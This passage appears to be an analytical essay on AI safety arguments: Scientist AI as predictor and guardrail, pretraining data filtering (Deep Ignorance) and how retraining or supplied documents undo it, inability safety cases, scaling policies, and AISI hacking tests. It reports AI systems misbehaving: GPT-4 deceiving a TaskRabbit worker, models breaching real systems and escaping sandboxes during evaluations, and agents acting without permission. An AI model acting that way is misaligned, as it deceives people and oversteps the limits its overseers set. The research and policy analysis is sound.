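The designers leave out goals to stop the system from pursuing ends of its own, and they add filters to stop users from supplying some. A thief who copied the weights would get the system's honest advice without the filters. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio worries about even a safe method "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is partly why LawZero has recruited a prominent board. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse and larger agents built on the predictor among the things its formal safety case doesn't cover.

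The same announcement says that LawZero is now working on agents. Bengio had hinted at this in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, which presented the non-agent as a possible first step towards safe agents. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that he could have explained the idea better and now thinks the predictor can become a capable agent while keeping its safety guarantees. The best-known attempt to leave agency out is therefore now partly an attempt to add it carefully. This is consistent with the designers' objection, which is to goals that develop inside a network where nobody can see them. They would rather have programmers write the goal into ordinary code, which people can read and delete, although a malicious programmer can write a goal there too.

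### Using the predictor as a guard

Bengio and colleagues expected other people to build agents anyway, so they also planned to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. It considers several plausible readings of the safety rules, because a clever agent may find a loophole in any single reading. If the risk is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

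Small risks add up when an agent takes many steps. If the threshold is a 0.1% chance of harm per action, 1,000 independent steps just under it carry about a 63% chance that at least one causes harm. The guardrail therefore has to assess the whole course of action as well as the next step, which requires it to predict where the agent's actions will lead.

That is one reason the guardrail has to be very capable. The 2025 paper requires it to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) turns this requirement into a dilemma. According to its mathematical results, a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to an AI more powerful than the filter. But if the trusted system is as capable as the untrusted one and costs about the same to run, there seems to be no reason to use the untrusted one.

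One answer is that checking a proposal is often easier than coming up with it. LawZero's overview makes a similar point about its design, in which one component may generate misleading arguments as long as a neutral one evaluates them. Checking is clearly easier for mathematical proofs, but less clearly so for a thousand lines of code from an agent trying to hide something.

In the short term, LawZero plans to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. Such a model has learned from human writing in the usual way, so it may have picked up the habits that the full design tries to leave out.

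### Knowledge the model never had

Leaving out knowledge is further along, because people have already built models this way. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model with open weights could stay ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse or forget such things, and users can generally undo that with a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the material before training began. Their approach makes sense if models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports.

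The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, about one in 12 overall. A milder version used a second program, for the last 50 billion tokens, to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

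It was hard to measure what the models didn't know, because always picking the longest of the four options on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects, common sense and reading.

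O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on specialist text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and filtering outperformed the earlier methods by more than a factor of ten. The models also still lacked the knowledge after retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which was enough to undo the strongest rival method.

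But the test ran for only 10,000 steps of retraining. That retraining used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which anyone could probably rent for about $100. The result rules out a quick, cheap repair, but it is weak evidence about what a well-funded group could do in a month.

Giving a model the missing information was also a much easier way to get around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each one. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well. The filtered models could still use knowledge that was missing from their weights, so a search engine could supply what the filter had removed. Adding the rival method, which disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden subject, made the filtered models bad at using the summaries too.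 No combination of defences withstood retraining and the summaries together.

This finding is a little less damaging than it sounds, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The test shows that the models could look up an answer, but not that they could reason like a specialist. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person with the same search engine could read the same page. The omission would fail more seriously if a model could read a hundred papers and explain to a beginner how they fit together, and current models are far better at that than these small ones were.

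A company that keeps its weights private could connect the filtered model to a library of sensitive papers only for users it has checked.

### What makes an omission last

In both cases, someone can supply the missing part without changing the model, because the model's remaining ability is general enough to use it. A loop gives the predictor a goal, and a document gives the filtered model the facts it lacks. A part is therefore hard to keep out if it fits into a prompt or a short program.

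Leaving a part out of an AI system gives more protection when the part is hard to find elsewhere. If a filter keeps widely published facts out of a model, an attacker can still look them up and supply them, but an attacker who needs unpublished facts has to discover them. Goals are the worst part to leave out by this standard, since everybody has some.

Who has the weights also matters. Filtering still offers some protection after a developer publishes the model, as it was meant to, but Scientist AI's filters work only while its owner keeps control of the weights.

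Researchers have also tried to make knowledge harder to restore once it has been left out. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching filtered models false biology, but the models often ended up knowing more of the real subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by pushing medical knowledge out of the model at intervals while it trained on filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Whether that is enough depends on what relearning costs after filtering alone. If it costs $500, a factor of 20 raises that to $10,000, which would deter most hobbyists but few criminal gangs.

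*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that two models can give identical answers to every question and still differ in how fast they would learn something new. Its experiments used the models from *Deep Ignorance* and rescaled numbers inside a filtered model without changing its behaviour. After the same retraining, the rescaled model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on the forbidden subject than the original did. A similar change to the unfiltered model lowered its score after retraining by 17.3 points. A test that confirms a part is missing therefore doesn't measure how hard it would be to put back.

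### Staying useful without the part

Filtering does little harm to a system's abilities outside the filtered subject, but it also denies honest biologists the system's help with that subject. Leaving out agency could weaken the system far more. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the best way to do science is usually to seek out information as an agent does, so a system that can't do this will be a worse scientist. It also gives a version of Armstrong's argument, that the system might advise building an agent.

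Bengio and colleagues reply that choosing an experiment doesn't require an agent. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment can't help us choose between them if both predict the same result, but it can settle the question if one predicts a yes and the other a no. A program can score proposed experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty, and people can then decide which to run. This seems right in principle, but it keeps a person in every cycle, and companies have been paying to remove the delay that causes.

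A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that a less agentic method might get less ability out of the same computation, so a developer who needs a given level of ability would have to train a bigger system. The extra computation might then bring back some of the agency the method was supposed to avoid. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger, and it may well differ from task to task.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI can be both useful for the hardest tasks and safe. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on their book's website, they describe a suggestion they once heard from senior people in AI. A company would build a superhumanly persuasive AI and use it only to talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. The AI would need no robots or laboratory. They argue that to persuade people who know its reputation and don't want to be persuaded,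 it would have to model them in great detail and steer their reactions, and an AI that can do that can do many other things. If ordinary good arguments would persuade the politicians, people can present them now.

They make the same complaint about an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs for a computer to check. They grant that it sounds safe and ask which theorem would stop the next developer from building something dangerous. The AI couldn't prove that it is safe to use, because that is not a mathematical statement. In their view, people who propose such plans picture a tightly limited AI when considering the danger and an almost unlimited one when considering the benefits.

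This is a good argument against plans to save the world with a narrow AI. It is much weaker against narrow AI in general, since programs that predict the shapes of proteins have been very useful to biologists even though they can't persuade people of anything. *Deep Ignorance* is also slight evidence against Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, because the filtered models lost knowledge of one subject but kept knowledge of related ones. However, the filtering removed facts and left the general skill of using them intact.

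Bengio and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that Scientist AI needs dangerous intelligence, since it is meant to match the agents it guards. But Bengio and colleagues deny that this intelligence will come with goals. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it will when they ask how an AI could be so capable without noticing that "its goals (whatever they are)" would be better served outside its operators' control. Researchers can start to test on small predictors whether training for accuracy alone produces goals, and LawZero has proposed experiments of this kind. Finding no goals in a small predictor would be encouraging, but it couldn't rule out goals that appear only in much more capable ones.

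## Arguing that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm

Scientist AI is meant to lack one particular part. Developers of ordinary models more often argue that a model is too weak to do the harm, even with every part that people are likely to add. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It usually appears in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and railway industries have long written safety cases.

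Anyone who makes the missing-part objection accepts premise (2), that the base system could do the harm with X, and relies on premise (3), the rule about the word "dangerous". A developer who makes an inability argument doesn't need that rule, and claims instead that premise (2) is false for every X that anyone could realistically supply. This claim is much harder to establish, but if established, it is a real reason to call the system safe.

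### What a developer has to show

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list what the argument needs:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has worked out how users or the AI itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any system able to carry out those plans could also do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.
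4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing while it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the users and the AI are.

"If nothing restricted the system" covers the case where anyone can download the weights. The developer therefore can't appeal to trained refusals, monitoring or a missing network connection, and has to count the scaffolds and extra training that strangers might add. An argument that relies on restrictions is a control argument. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diamond, which is safe from an infant who can't walk, but safe from a jailed robber only while the robber stays in jail. "It can't reach the internet" describes a restriction, like the jail, though people often present it as a claim that the system lacks the ability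 to do harm.

Testers need proxy tasks because they can't ask a model to build a biological weapon and see what happens. They might instead check whether the model scores above 50% on questions about the subject. If the proxy is a necessary step, a model that fails it can't do the harm, but a model that passes may still be harmless. A cautious developer will therefore choose easy proxies, which its models will pass before they can do the harm, and it will then no longer be able to use those proxies to argue that the models are safe.

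To look for latent capabilities, members of the red team do the tasks themselves and fine-tune the model on a record of how they did them. Greenblatt and Roger's experiments with password-locked models suggest that this often works, but Clymer and colleagues warn that researchers don't yet understand well when it does. The model might have a method that the demonstrations don't include, the demonstrations might be too few or too alike, and a sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training.

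Repeated failure is also weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A model with a true success rate of 5% at some attack has about a 54% chance of failing 12 test runs in a row (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54), in which case the testers may well report that it can't carry out the attack. An attacker who makes 50 attempts then has a 92% chance of at least one success, provided that the attempts are independent and the failures have no consequences. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 runs without a success.

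The requirement most relevant to missing parts is that the system must keep failing. A developer can meet it by showing a margin of safety, where the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks. The developer can also watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous, but this works only if nobody else has the weights, so a developer who publishes them must rely on the margin. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, OpenAI's text predictor from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even with GPT-2 in mind they say it is difficult to rule out that later scaffolds will make a model dangerous.

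They consider tests of dangerous abilities practical and potentially very strong evidence, but expect the tests to stop working for very capable systems. An AI that can do half of all intellectual work could probably also earn money online and pay for copies of itself, one of the abilities the tests are supposed to rule out. Developers would then have to rely on restrictions or on evidence that the AI behaves well.

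### One argument worked through

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at AISI, wrote a detailed inability argument about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide that claim into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. A developer should test at least the scenarios that require the least skill, since a system too weak for those is probably too weak for the others.

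In the example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as the power supply. The developer has to show that the AI can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a deliberately flawed system.

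To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises with a search engine and 18% with the AI, while apprentices solve 40%. A data analyst could also put the model in a scaffold, so the developer tests the resulting agent, which solves 22%. Both AI results are well below 40%, so the developer concludes that the AI can't raise a data analyst to an apprentice's level.

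This conclusion also requires that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would. A future enhancement can make the second claim false. Suppose someone publishes a scaffold eight months later that lets the same model solve 45% of the exercises. The original measurement was accurate, but it no longer supports the conclusion.

Even careful testers may underestimate what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues point out that people who find a better scaffold may keep it secret, and that a government may have training material that testers lack, such as a private database of software flaws. They therefore recommend conservative thresholds. But to allow for a scaffold that doubles a model's score, the developer in the example would have had to set the threshold at 20%, which the model had already exceeded.

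The template's definitions also have a gap. Testing counts as inadequate if it falls short of what the attacker could foreseeably do with the model. If nobody could have foreseen the new scaffold, the testing was adequate but the conclusion is still wrong. The template includes no evidence for the assumption that weak testing and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the AI) are the only important reasons for underestimating a model, and an unforeseeable enhancement is a third.

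If the argument fails after release, the developer is supposed to follow an emergency plan and take the system offline, but Goemans and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Evaluators also have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read a "risk case" from outside experts alongside the developer's safety case, which would make the decision more like a trial.

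The template covers a person helped by an AI. In 2024 its designers considered attacks by AI systems acting alone still speculative, and left them for later work.

### Assuming that somebody will supply the rest

A year earlier, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler rule in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. A misaligned model is one that applies its abilities in ways its developer didn't intend. Extreme harm means something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

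Under this rule, nobody can defend a model by saying that it has no goals or that its users mean well, because the evaluator assumes the opposite. Karnofsky's printing planner counts as highly dangerous even if it does nothing until someone asks it a question. The rule still allows a developer to release such a model, but only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

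The rule is less strict about missing abilities, since a model that lacks one may be unable to do the harm. But Shevlane and colleagues point out that users can sometimes supply the missing ability, or hired humans or other AI systems can do the work. They mention a safety test in which GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. It wrote convincing but deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get the worker to solve it.

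If users may supply any missing ability, the rule counts even a spreadsheet as dangerous. An evaluator has to decide which abilities are easy enough to get elsewhere, and the rule includes no test for this. A user can easily hire someone who knows a foreign language, but skill at finding unknown flaws in well-protected software is hard to get, or at least it was until recently.

A harder problem is that two models might each have a different half of what an attack needs, so both would pass if tested separately. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to consider how their systems could cause harm together, but this covers only the systems that one developer plans to deploy, not a rival's models or models that don't exist yet. Shevlane and colleagues accept this as a limit of testing, because a model might later use more advanced models as tools.

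### When the jail depends on the prisoner

Lack of access is a special case because the abilities needed to get access overlap with those needed to do harm. A model that can break into a power company's network may also be able to break out of a test environment. An AI with no network connection still lacks the access it needs, but the better it gets at hacking, the less its developer can treat that as evidence that it is safe.

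Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model could carry out a serious attack and, from experience with weaker models, a 1% chance that it will reach the internet. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.05%. But a model skilled enough for the attack may also be more likely to reach the internet than the weaker models were. If it would do so half the time, the chance of both is 2.5%, or 50 times higher.

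After models got onto the internet during OpenAI's tests in July 2026, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. AISI had a similar incident in a routine cyber test, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Earlier in the year, AISI had put an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tried to hide its location from it. The agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Here the missing part was knowledge rather than access, but the agent supplied it in much the same way.

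Isolation still helps, because a computer with no physical connection to anything else is hard to escape by skill alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes frontier training with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to get out. OpenAI concludes that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. A safety case that argues from lack of access therefore also depends on what the model is able to do. The developer must show that the model can't defeat the barrier, and must show it again for each stronger model.

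### How companies allow for later improvements

The largest AI companies have published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy defined levels of capability and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy was therefore a series of inability arguments, because Anthropic could go without the next set of safeguards only while it could show that its models had not reached the next level.

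Anthropic's 2023 policy was unusually specific about its safety margin. The company planned to retest its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of training with improvements in method. It also planned to retest every three months regardless, to catch better tools and fine-tuning. The tests were meant to give warning about a sixfold increase in effective compute before the level that worried the company. Going by the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated, a single new part could have used up that margin, at least for some tasks. The quarterly retest was a sensible precaution against this, but Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months the following year.

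Anthropic replaced much of this in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies on published risk reports and includes a procedure for outside review. The trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request such a review since April, as Anthropic announced with an earlier version. A risk report can cover more than a fixed threshold can, including a scaffold released a month earlier. The advantage of a fixed multiple is that outsiders can tell when a company has exceeded it.

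Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, was similar in design to Anthropic's early policy. The company aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under the 2025 version, the company's testers try to give a model the kind of scaffold that people are likely to build around it, and they can test more often if progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small.

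OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, together with the best scaffolds available at the time. This suits an inability argument, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI reassesses models more in response to events than on a fixed schedule. New evidence can reopen an assessment, and so can a change in how people can access the model, such as the release of its weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, supplemented by in-depth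 reviews.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for hacking (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Although it had not shown that the model was that capable, it tightened security and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard. Once OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability, it acted as if the model had it. This seems right, since otherwise a developer could benefit from testing badly. On 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

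By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and in November it described new safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. For OpenAI's strongest models, the safety cases have to rely on safeguards and good behaviour, because OpenAI can no longer claim, at least for hacking, that the models can't do the harm.

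### From the small network to the hardest one

AISI's 2026 tests on simulated company networks show how quickly an inability argument can go out of date. They require the AI to carry out a whole attack by itself, a kind of test that Goemans and colleagues had left for future work.

| 2026 | Network | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
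| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a cyberattack test with 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole test. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The conditions were generous because the model already had access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms had no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks,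 but said it couldn't tell how the model would do against good defences.

Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of the model then completed it in three of ten attempts. A safety case that relied on the April failure would have been out of date after about a month, and a company that retested every three months could have missed the change.

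AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

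The December test conditions matter as much as the scores. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and allowed no internet access. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled an important Windows security feature for technical reasons, that the software lacked the latest updates, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details, so the test didn't show that the models could break in from outside.

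As Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the result therefore does not prove that AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a good security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. An argument that a model cannot do harm needs an upper limit on what the model can do, which no test of this kind can provide. AISI's figures are a minimum, since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve on them.

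Some inability claims still hold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". A developer could still argue from that result that the model is safe, but scores rose so much in one generation that the argument may not hold for long.

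As with GPT-3, most of this progress came from new models rather than additions to old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed Zero Energy in December, months after its release, with whatever scaffold AISI gave it. An argument that this particular model could not do the harm might therefore have held for longer than the same argument about whichever model was OpenAI's best at the time.

How long a margin lasts depends on how fast models improve. If the difficulty of the tasks they can complete doubles every D months, a margin of a factor of m lasts D × log₂(m) months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, so a fourfold margin would have lasted 16 months. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, which shortens the same margin to just over nine months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding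 past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. If an evaluator had approved a safety case for a fixed period in late 2025, the approval would have needed a new expiry date within months.

AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in most of 2025. If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the measured gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability. If they do, their developers won't be able to argue that the models are safe because they can't do the harm, and won't be able to stop users from removing the safeguards.

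## Whether to regulate the model or its use

When a developer can't claim that its model is too weak to do harm and can't restrict how people use it, a government might stop judging the model and instead guard the places where someone could do harm with it, such as inboxes, company networks and DNA laboratories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, recommended roughly this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Their argument is probably the best version of the missing-part objection because it doesn't depend on premise (3), the rule about the word "dangerous".

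Their main example is phishing, where an attacker's email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention an urgent deadline and an attached file, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. So a developer can't prevent a model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing emails at all.

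In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, they extended the example to a whole attack. The attacker has an AI scan social media for personal details, choose targets, and write a message to each. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The attacker's own program connects them into an attack. That program is the missing part in this example and the only evidence of the attacker's intent, and the model has no access to it.

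Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and browser warnings work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message, and checks on who buys dangerous materials work against anyone trying to make a biological weapon. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They don't object to training models to refuse, which deters casual attackers. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to watch for misuse and report it, because hundreds of requests from one account give an investigator more evidence than a single request gives a model.

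The choice of model still matters for safety, even though a model often can't distinguish a good request from a bad one. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The rest of the setup hardly changed, so most of the difference must have come from the model.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 post that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others belong elsewhere, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, since they make exceptions too. They and Cullen disagree about how common the exceptions are, and hacking now looks like a much bigger exception than it did in 2024.

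### What a model adds

Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds, given the tools people already have and the defences already in place. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies a year. A new model comes out, and they use it in 400 break-ins the following year, but the total rises only to 1,030 because 370 of the 400 would have happened anyway. The model's marginal contribution is the other 30. Counting all 400 would exaggerate the danger, but the model still added to it, even though criminals already had other tools.

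This standard deals well with the objection that everything is one part away from harm, since a spreadsheet adds nothing to what a superhuman planner could do without it. It can also give different answers for different uses of the same model. A framework that Narayanan and Kapoor helped write found that open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of someone without consent. The finding on software flaws was about the models of the time, and a regulator would have to repeat the analysis for those of 2026.

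The standard also assumes that models differ in how much danger they add. If safety did not depend on the model, every model would have the same marginal risk.

Small additions to risk are a harder problem. If each new model raises the number of break-ins by 3%, 24 releases double the number (1.03^24 ≈ 2.03). Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3%, because each one's starting point includes all the earlier models. If two companies publish equally capable models on the same day, neither model adds any risk given that the other is available, even if the two together cause a disaster.

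A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2024. But after a few years, that rule would keep a newcomer from releasing a model no more harmful than dozens already in circulation, which would benefit established companies without making anyone safer.

### When the last defence is slow

Defenses at the harmful step work only if they are ready in time. Email scanners, for example, have had decades to improve. For software flaws, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI tends to help defenders, who can search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them.

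AI is finding flaws as they expected, but repairs haven't kept up. According to Aspen Digital, by late May 2026 software maintainers had fixed only 75 of the AI-discovered flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and several asked the company to slow down because they couldn't produce fixes fast enough. An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, describes the central risk to national security as defenders failing to keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automating their work.

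Yet controlling the model hasn't worked well against hacking either. Aspen Digital also describes how Niels Provos, a security researcher, reproduced findings from Anthropic's Mythos by adding a scaffold to weaker models that anyone could buy. The following month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent action on AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred that the agencies believe nobody can now restrict these abilities to people who mean well. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something like this, because the knowledge needed to build capable models was already widespread.

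If they are right, defenders have to rely on repairs, however slow. But because open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, a developer that keeps the weights of a leading model private may give maintainers about half a year to make those repairs. The extra time helps a lot if maintainers use it to fix the most dangerous flaws, but very little if they let the reports pile up.

A company can withdraw a hosted model when a defence turns out to be weaker than expected, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published. This matters most for a model that could already do much more than the tools and systems anyone has connected it to allow.

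### Improvements from outside the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) takes a view between these. It defines model-level governance as rules and company policies that depend on what a particular model can do, such as dangerous-capability tests before release. It concludes that this governance is still necessary but is becoming less effective, because more of the improvement in AI now comes from outside the base model. It recommends that governments keep this kind of control and add others.

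They divide these outside improvements into three kinds. One is using more computing power when the model runs. A new method for doing this let an open model with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's otherwise much stronger o3-mini. This weakens any policy that relies on closed models staying ahead.

The missing part can also be better software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a group backed by the Chinese state built elaborate software around Claude Code to use it for hacking.

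The remaining kind comes from assets that few people have, such as classified weapons research or a secret list of software flaws. A developer can't test what its model would do with these because it doesn't have them, but few people could add this part.

One objection is that the model is still the right thing to control, because the most impressive scaffolds have used the best models. Goemans and colleagues agree about the scaffolds, but answer that as cheap models improve, more people can achieve something dangerous, even if the most dangerous things still require a leading model.

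Their most useful suggestion is that testers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, because finding the most it could ever do is becoming hopeless. This estimate is close to a measure of the distance to harm. They also suggest that developers retest released models when new techniques appear, and that a company bear some responsibility if its product is far more capable than the model inside it.

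They are less confident about the alternatives. Cloud providers could look for suspicious content combined with a surge in computing use, but privacy law and cost may make that impossible. Rules for organisations do little about open weights, because nobody is in charge of everyone who downloads them.

Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share its duties with other companies under such a plan, so there is reason for some caution. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell AI models, also warn against making developers responsible for settings they can't foresee.

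### Who answers for a modified model

Lawmakers have had to decide who is responsible when one company builds a model and another changes it. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have given most of the responsibility to the original developer. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths. Derivatives included modified copies and copies combined with other software.

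Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned such a model would have become responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible after nearly every cheap improvement. But the bill also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm, an exclusion that covers the spreadsheet but not the planner.

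Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he objected that it applied to models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting. He also said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability.

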